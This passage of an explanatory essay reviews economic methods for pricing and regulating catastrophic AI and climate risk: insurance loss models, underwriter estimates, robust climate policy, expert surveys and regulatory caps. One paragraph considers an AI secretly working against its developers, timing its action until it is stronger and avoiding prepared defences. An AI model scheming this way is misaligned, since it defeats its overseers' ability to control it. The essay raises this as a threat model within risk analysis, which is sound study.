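The stories can be useful even if the numbers are poor. One in the paper describes a terrorist's chemical attack on the New York subway, planned with an AI model's help. A story like this should contain at least one step where a different action would have prevented the loss. In this one, the company that runs the model could notice the request and alert the police. Finding such a step does not require knowing the probability of the attack.

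### A random number of losses of random size

To turn the estimates into a total, *Dark Speculation* uses a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process:

Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of catastrophes in a period, and each Z is the cost of one of them. Both are random. Catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate λ per year, whatever happened before. (This λ is a frequency and has nothing to do with Weitzman's λ, the value of avoiding extinction.) If the average cost of a catastrophe is ξ (xi) and the standard deviation of the cost is σ, then

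Average loss per year = λ × ξ

Variance per year = λ × (σ² + ξ²)

Risks with the same average annual loss can differ greatly in how often events happen and how much each one costs. The table compares three risks that each cost $10 billion a year on average. For simplicity, every event of a given kind costs the same.

| Events per year | Cost of each event | Standard deviation of yearly loss | Share of years with no loss |
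|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $1 billion | Almost none |
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 37% |
| 0.02 (one in 50 years) | $500 billion | $71 billion | 98% |

An insurer could cover the first risk from its yearly premiums. To cover the third, it would need at least $500 billion in reserve, although it would pay out nothing in most decades.

The paper's full model also includes small, continuous losses. The cycle of stories and estimates excludes these by design, so it doesn't capture harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of skills in Meng's model.

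### What the unimaginative analyst misses

Suppose an analyst does not take part in the cycle but might still hear of a scenario. Let π be the chance that the analyst considers it. Compared with the result of the cycle, the analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is off on average by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

For the $500 billion event that happens once in 50 years, λ is 0.02. If π is 30%, the result is

(0.3 − 1) × 0.02 × $500 billion = −$7 billion

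Seven analysts in ten therefore miss the whole $10 billion a year of expected loss and the other three miss nothing, so the average shortfall is $7 billion a year. Analysts also underestimate how much losses vary. Their average variance implies a standard deviation of $39 billion instead of $71 billion. With ten separate scenarios of this kind, the average shortfall in expected loss would be $70 billion a year. If public discussion later raises π to 80%, the shortfall for one scenario drops to $2 billion. The method is therefore most valuable early on, before other people have thought of the same dangers.

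But the formula measures the distance from the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the true expected loss is $10 billion a year and the underwriters put it at $30 billion. The cycle then overstates the loss by $20 billion. Analysts who hear of the scenario only three times in ten, and accept the underwriters' figure when they do, arrive at $9 billion on average, which is much closer to the truth, though only by luck. Writing scenarios therefore improves the estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate. The threefold error in this example is small compared with the 54-fold range for the blackouts.

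The paper assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, so that they make the total less precise without pushing it up or down. The errors will not cancel if most underwriters share the same mistaken belief.

The formula also excludes scenarios that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and his co-authors warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left. Comparing lists from independent teams would give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose two teams write 40 scenarios each, and 10 appear on both lists. If each team were equally likely to think of any scenario, the total would be about 40 × 40 / 10 = 160. The teams have found 70, so about 90 are missing. In practice, teams that have read the same books and seen the same films will overlap more, so the number missing is probably higher.

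### Fat tails and clustered disasters

The proofs in *Dark Speculation* require the average cost of a catastrophe to be finite. They also derive the average of the squared cost, the cubed cost and so on from a single formula, the moment-generating function, which works only if all those averages are finite too. Fat-tailed losses break this condition:

- If a cost ten times as large is ten times as rare, the average cost is already infinite.
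- If it is 100 times as rare, the average is finite but the variance is infinite.
- If it is 1,000 times as rare, both are finite, but the average of the cubed cost is not.

The proofs therefore do not cover any of these cases. Carpenter and his co-authors say that their framework can handle even catastrophes with massive extremes, and they cite other work on insurance models that does so. They are partly right, because the $7 billion calculation requires only a finite average. Someone could therefore prove the same formula for the second and third cases without the moment-generating function. The formula for the variance would hold only in the third. In the first case the shortfall is infinite, which is Weitzman's problem again.

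Capping every loss at the price of extinction would make all the averages finite, but they would still depend on the worst event anyone writes down. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and catastrophes costing at least ten times as much are ten times as rare. With a cap at the Playbook's $543.5 trillion, the average catastrophe costs $14 billion. If a team's worst scenario costs $100 billion and it counts anything larger as $100 billion, its average is only $5.6 billion. This repeats the Lucretius problem, except that the team treats the worst event it has imagined, rather than the worst observed, as the worst possible.

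The constant arrival rate is a separate problem because it implies that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, yet hackers who find a weakness usually exploit it more than once. The paper acknowledges this, and also that damage to one system, such as a power grid, can spread to others. It argues that its main conclusion, that imagining more events is valuable, still holds when risks are linked. That seems right, though the dollar figures would change.

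The paper also defends the constant rate for an AI that is secretly working against its developers, because such a system would avoid giving any sign of when it might act. But a system can be unpredictable without acting at a constant rate. If it wanted to succeed, it would have reason to wait until it was stronger, and the rate would then rise. It might also avoid the attacks that people had prepared for. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios secret, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

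### Checking the underwriters

An underwriter who prices car insurance badly finds out within a year or two, but *Dark Speculation* concedes that there is "no reality check" for an imagined catastrophe. Years without a disaster are only weak evidence of how rare it is, because ten in a row would have an 82% chance if it happened once in 50 years on average and a 98% chance if it happened once in 500.

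Trout and colleagues give an example in which underwriters estimated a risk well with very little data. Insurers of nuclear power plants estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report from the same period gave an estimate of once in 20,000 years. A later study found that only the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to the insurers' inspections and engineering staff.

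Estimates of reactor accidents can also be checked against the record of many reactors. If 100 reactors run for ten years, the insurers' figure implies two or three serious accidents, while the government's implies a 95% chance of none. AI agents run in far larger numbers, so estimates of their ordinary failures should be at least as easy to check. Estimates for a loss of control that affects the whole world can't be checked this way, because there is no series of trials. The nuclear case shows that careful underwriters can beat official experts, but it is a single success, and people who want insurers to cover AI have an incentive to cite it.

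### What insurers know about AI losses

Insurers have so far collected little information about AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap proves little by itself, but it is a reason for caution about a method that relies on underwriters to correct other people's exaggerations.

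The data on frequency are mildly encouraging. From 2023 to 2025, an index of reported AI incidents doubled each year, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Reported incidents therefore quadrupled over the two years, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm.

Trout and colleagues are more worried about severity. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families were also bringing wrongful death cases against AI companies. Trout and colleagues see these cases as signs that the tail of the loss distribution is thickening.

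The cases support this only weakly. The largest loss on record tends to rise with the number of incidents, even when the distribution of losses stays the same. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, four times as many incidents will typically produce a largest loss four times as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much greater than that, but the cases were selected from an incomplete record.

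A better reason to expect a fat tail is that many companies depend on the same systems. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could cause thousands of claims at once. A shared fault turns something like the first row in the table of three risks into something like the third. This danger is reduced because each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on them keep a backup from another supplier.

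Insurers currently exclude failures of the underlying models and limit cover to tens of millions of dollars, so their claims will contain no information about larger losses. Such gaps in cover can last for decades, as they have in cyber insurance, which still covers only 1–10% of all losses from cyberattacks.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. Ten of the Playbook's twelve scenarios cost more. This weakens the case for asking underwriters in particular for estimates. Underwriters' estimates deserve respect largely because underwriters lose money when they are wrong, and they have no money at stake in a disaster they would never insure.

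Underwriters may also be pricing the smaller part of the loss. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage that then costs the US several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdraw cover and companies stop adopting AI. They compare it with the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism cover halted construction projects and grounded flights until the government stepped in. If they are right, an exercise like the one in Atlanta, which adds up insured losses, would miss more than nine-tenths of the cost.

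They want AI scenarios that include figures as well as a story, for example the loss with a 1-in-250 chance of being exceeded in any year. They suggest that the US terrorism insurance programme could commission some of these scenarios. To answer such a request as insurers answered the one about Atlanta, an insurer would need to know which of its customers depend on which AI model. Trout and colleagues say that nobody tracks this systematically.

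## How can policy be set when no damage function can be defended?

Governments may have to decide how fast AI should develop before anyone knows how the losses it causes rise with its capability. Suppose a government has narrowed the possibilities to three damage functions. It can allow fast development or slow it at a cost of 8% of output. The table gives invented losses as a share of output, including that cost.

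| Damage function | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 9% |
| Middling | 4% | 10% |
| Steep | 24% | 14% |
| Average | 10% | 11% |

Someone who considers the three functions equally likely and wants the lowest average loss will choose fast development. Jones averages in much the same way when he draws his uncertain inputs at random. Someone who wants to minimize the worst loss will choose slow development, where the loss is at most 14%.

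Policymakers can also cap the risk and choose the cheapest policy that stays under the cap. If the chance of losing more than 20% of output must stay below 10%, only slow development qualifies, because fast development has a one-in-three chance of losing 24%. If the cap applies to losses above 25%, both policies qualify and fast development is cheaper. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still choose different policies because they set different caps.

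### One policy tested against a hundred models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, looked for a climate policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right. They measured regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy under the correct model. In the table above, fast development has a regret of 10 points if the steep function is right and zero otherwise. Slow development has regrets of 7, 6 and 0, so a government that minimises the maximum regret would choose it.

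They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five damage functions. The damage functions were the DICE-2023 quadratic, two curves from Howard and Sterner, a model that adds up losses in four sectors, and the growth equation of Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models.

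The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and removes carbon from the air after that. About 80% of the other paths reach net zero later, and 30% do so only after 2100. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and ranges from 1.8 to 5°C. On the path with the smallest maximum regret, it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. Each of these figures is an average over uncertain climate parameters.

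The robust path is strict because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes four times as much regret, on average, as a shortfall of the same size, and 15 times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that gives the highest average welfare across the 100 models, and it reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They conclude that aversion to regret calls for faster cuts than averaging does. But they report another result that makes this comparison hard to interpret. The path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, and average regret is

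Average regret = average of the best possible welfare − average welfare under the policy

The best possible welfare in each model does not depend on the policy chosen, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare. The two paths should therefore be nearly identical. However, the low-regret path was picked from a list of 100 paths, while the averaging path was calculated separately. The thirty-year gap may come from the limited list or from different constraints on the calculation, but a dislike of regret cannot explain it.

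A larger weakness is that the most extreme function on the list has the most influence. If the government in the first table removed the steep function, it would choose fast development under every rule. Somebody therefore has to decide which functions are credible. Rennels and colleagues used published, peer-reviewed ones, but the retracted *Nature* estimate would have met that standard in 2024. They also had to limit the growth equation by hand, because it made cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer.

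Their study leaves out most tipping points, and its policies never change as people learn. It also uses only one basic equation for the cost of cutting emissions, so it may understate the regret from cutting too fast.

A similar study of AI might not favour caution so clearly. It would have to include models in which AI causes extinction and models in which it halves the ordinary death rate, as in one of Jones's cases. Moving either too fast or too slowly could then cause enormous regret.

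### Asking experts about large losses

Pindyck, who considers the damage functions in climate models arbitrary, would skip them and ask experts how likely a very large loss is. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, turns the answers into a carbon price:

Average social cost of carbon = losses avoided / emissions cut to avoid them

Both amounts are discounted totals over all future years. The losses are those from outcomes in which climate change reduces world output by 20% or more.

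He illustrates the method with a hypothetical expert who sees a 5% chance of losing 20% of output in 50 years and a 4% chance of losing half. Smaller losses, or none, account for the other 91%. The expected loss is 5.1%, and ruling out these two outcomes lowers it to 2.3%. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2%, avoiding them is worth 1.18 years of today's world output. If emissions have to fall by 2% a year instead of rising by 2%, the total cut equals about 33 years of today's emissions. If yearly output is roughly $100 trillion and yearly emissions are roughly 40 billion tonnes, the carbon price is $89 a tonne.

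The calculation is short enough to check by hand. But the result is proportional to the probability that experts know least about, so halving the 9% chance of a large loss halves the carbon price.

For the real survey, Pindyck searched for climate change publications from the previous ten years, took the most cited tenth in each field and emailed 6,833 of their authors in the spring of 2016. He asked for the probability that, without further policy, climate change would reduce world output in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked how fast emissions could grow while keeping the chance of losing 20% or more near zero. About 1,000 people responded, but about 9% of those he contacted gave usable answers.

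| Respondents | Average carbon price implied by their answers |
|---|---|
| Economists | $174 |
| Climate scientists | $316 |
| All | $291 |

The US government's figure at the time was about $40. The individual estimates varied widely, mainly because people disagreed about the probabilities. A third were below $100 and a few were above $1,000. When Pindyck fitted a single distribution to everyone's answers, the chance of losing at least 20% of output was about 26%, and the carbon price was between $209 and $295. The carbon price was between $108 and $138 for the people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5.

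Pindyck acknowledges that respondents may have misunderstood questions or rounded their probabilities, and he could not interview them to find out. People who worry about climate change may also have been more likely to reply. He accepts that some respondents probably took their opinions from the models he wants to replace.

His method also keeps a functional form of its own, for how losses grow over time:

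Loss after t years = maximum loss × (1 − e^(−βt))

For the whole group, β is 0.0024, so a loss of 50% of output after 50 years reaches 100% after about 107 years and continues to rise. As written, the formula includes the impossible losses above 100%, which raises the carbon price. Asking about outcomes avoids having to specify the link from temperature to damage, but it still requires an assumption about what happens after the date in the question.

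As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose keeping the climate models and calibrating them with experts' answers. The losses would stay consistent over time, but somebody would still have to choose the shape of the damage function.

For AI, the best-known survey is the one Jones cites, of more than 2,500 researchers. It dates from 2023, before the break-ins of 2026, and only about 15% of those contacted took part. One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way to reach that outcome, so estimates for the second question should have been no higher than for the first. But the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question.

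Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording still matters for policy. Under Jones's welfare formula with η = 2, people would give up 23% of their consumption to remove a 5% risk and 37.5% to remove a 10% risk. These answers also provide only half of what Pindyck's method needs. Someone would also have to ask how much slower AI development must be for the risk to fall close to zero.

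### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A government could decide how much risk it will accept and look for the cheapest way to stay below that level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that promises to cap the whole industry's hazard of catastrophe at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

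The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. With no safety knowledge, operating the final system would by itself carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator has promised to add no more than 12, which leaves at most 30 months for research. Research must therefore be at least 17.2 / 30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes for the regulator to keep both promises.

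Meeting that condition may not be enough, because a company also needs computing power for development. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then repeating the original development path. Because the company's computing power keeps growing, this leaves seven-eighths of it for safety research in the second phase. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

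| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for | Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary research | Can it keep both promises? | AI services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Less than 4.8% | No | – |
| 57–69% | 4.8–5.8% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | 5.8% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | 8.3% | Yes | 4.1% |

At 69%, customers receive no services until development ends after 30 months. At 100%, the cheapest plan of this kind needs 7.5 months of pure safety research, after which customers get 39% of the computing power. The chance of catastrophe is about 8% in both rows, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's fitted scenario.

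Better evidence about safety research could therefore save customers a lot, or show that the regulator cannot keep both promises. It could not keep both if a month of research removed only 3.6% of later hazard, as a more pessimistic judgment from the AI Futures Project would imply.

A monthly ceiling is also a poor guide to the total risk. A hazard of exactly 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. An immediate 12-month pause for safety research, followed by development at the original pace, would cut the total risk to 15%. Yet the ceiling rules out this plan because the hazard would reach about 0.13 a month at the end. Gan suggests a budget for the cumulative hazard instead, which seems better because people care mainly about whether the catastrophe happens at all.

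Regulators could also fix how companies divide their computing power, for example by reserving minimum shares for customers and safety research. This sets the length of the delay in advance but leaves the risk uncertain. In Gan's example, the delay under such a rule is exactly the 12 months allowed. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. A ceiling on the hazard would instead leave the delay uncertain, at 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

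The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz support a similar approach to climate policy, in which governments agree on a limit to warming and then work out the carbon price needed to meet it. The main advantage is that governments do not need to put a money value on the damage from each degree of warming. Pindyck objects that nobody knows whether governments' chosen targets are the best for society. A limit of 2°C still reflects a judgment that avoiding the harm beyond it is worth the cost.

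One practical advantage of temperature limits over Gan's ceiling is that scientists can measure temperature. Nobody can measure the monthly hazard of AI catastrophe, so outside assessors would have to estimate it with something like a hazard function. A limit on computing power would be more like a temperature limit and easier to check, but the same amount of computing power may become more or less dangerous over time.

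### A quota for the worst case

A regulator may know even less than Gan assumes. For example, it may not know what companies will discover about the dangers, or when. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask which policy does best if companies learn in the way that is worst for society. They cite forecasts of extreme AI risk whose 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100, and point out that learning in advance may not be possible.

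The set-up resembles that of their speed-limit model, except that the firm learns only by scaling up the technology, not by waiting. The best worst-case policy is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on scale, with no further tax below the quota.

For a simple example, let x be the scale of the technology and suppose there is an 80% chance that it is good. If it is good, society and the firm each gain $10 billion × x. If it is bad, society loses $10 billion × x² and the firm loses $5 billion × x². In billions of dollars, the expected gains are

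Society: 8x − 2x²

Firm: 8x − x²

Society does best at a scale of 2 and the firm at 4. A regulator that does not care about fee revenue sets the quota at 2. If it values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of any other benefit, it sets the quota at about 2.7 and charges the firm $14 billion to take part.

The quota protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the firm has reached a scale of 6 without an accident and is now 90% sure that the technology is good. The firm wants to continue if it is at least 86% sure, but society would want it to continue only if it were at least 92% sure. Under a simple tax on scale, each period without an accident could leave the firm just confident enough to go on, and society's expected losses could grow without limit. Dangers such as an engineered pandemic fit this pattern because no harm occurs before the disaster itself.

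The quota that provides this protection also holds back good technologies. If the firm became justifiably 99% sure that its technology was good, the best scale for society would be about 50, with an expected gain of $245 billion. At the quota of 2, the expected gain is only $19 billion. The firm cannot solve the problem by reporting how sure it is, because it would also claim to be 99% sure if it were only 90% sure.

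Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that learns for itself should adjust the quota when, and only when, its own beliefs change. The adaptive speed limit they proposed in 2026 develops this idea. Both policies are limited by what the regulator itself knows, which is an argument for hiring experts who can test AI systems independently.

They compare the quota to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products under limited conditions. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The comparison supports leaving companies free within firm limits, but it does not help to choose those limits.

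Choosing a quota requires a damage function, as choosing the speed limit does. A regulator could assume the worst plausible damage, but the quota would then depend on what the regulator considers plausible. In the example, making the harm to society ten times as large lowers the quota from 2 to 0.2. If the regulator cannot put any upper limit on the harm, the quota falls to zero.

### What an explicit model adds

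Each of these methods avoids part of a damage function but still requires a judgment about damage elsewhere. This supports the general argument Nordhaus and others have made for integrated assessment, that every policy implies a valuation of the harm and a model makes that valuation explicit.

If the mild and middling functions in the first table are equally likely, slow development has the lower expected loss only when the steep function has at least a 39% chance of being right. The calculation shows that someone who prefers slow development must either believe the steep function is that likely or give extra weight to large losses. Either position may be reasonable.

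The same reasoning applies to Gan's results, although Gan does not convert risk into money. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan with the smallest loss of service deprives customers of 4.1% of five years of AI services and leaves an 8% risk of a permanent loss of human control. The plan that deprives them of 13% leaves a 2% risk. A regulator that chose the first plan would be refusing to give up another 8.9% of those services to cut the risk by 6 percentage points. That choice implies that avoiding a permanent loss of human control is worth less than about one and a half times five years of AI services (8.9 / 6), a valuation few people would accept once they saw it.

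The defence works well here because the implied value is so low that it would still be too low after correcting for moderate errors. It also works when all the credible inputs support the same decision, as with Jones's risk limits. For example, experts who put the chance of the steep function between 10% and 30% can all accept fast development if they want the lowest expected loss.

It fails when people treat a model's output as a measurement. Pindyck complains that a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge", and the central banks that adopted the *Nature* estimate made this mistake. The estimate gave a specific loss for a specific year, which was more convenient than a wide range but much less reliable. The problem is worse for AI, because even the implied valuations contain invented numbers. If the more expensive plan cut the risk by only 0.06 points instead of 6, a regulator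 could reject it and still value human control at almost 150 times five years of AI services.
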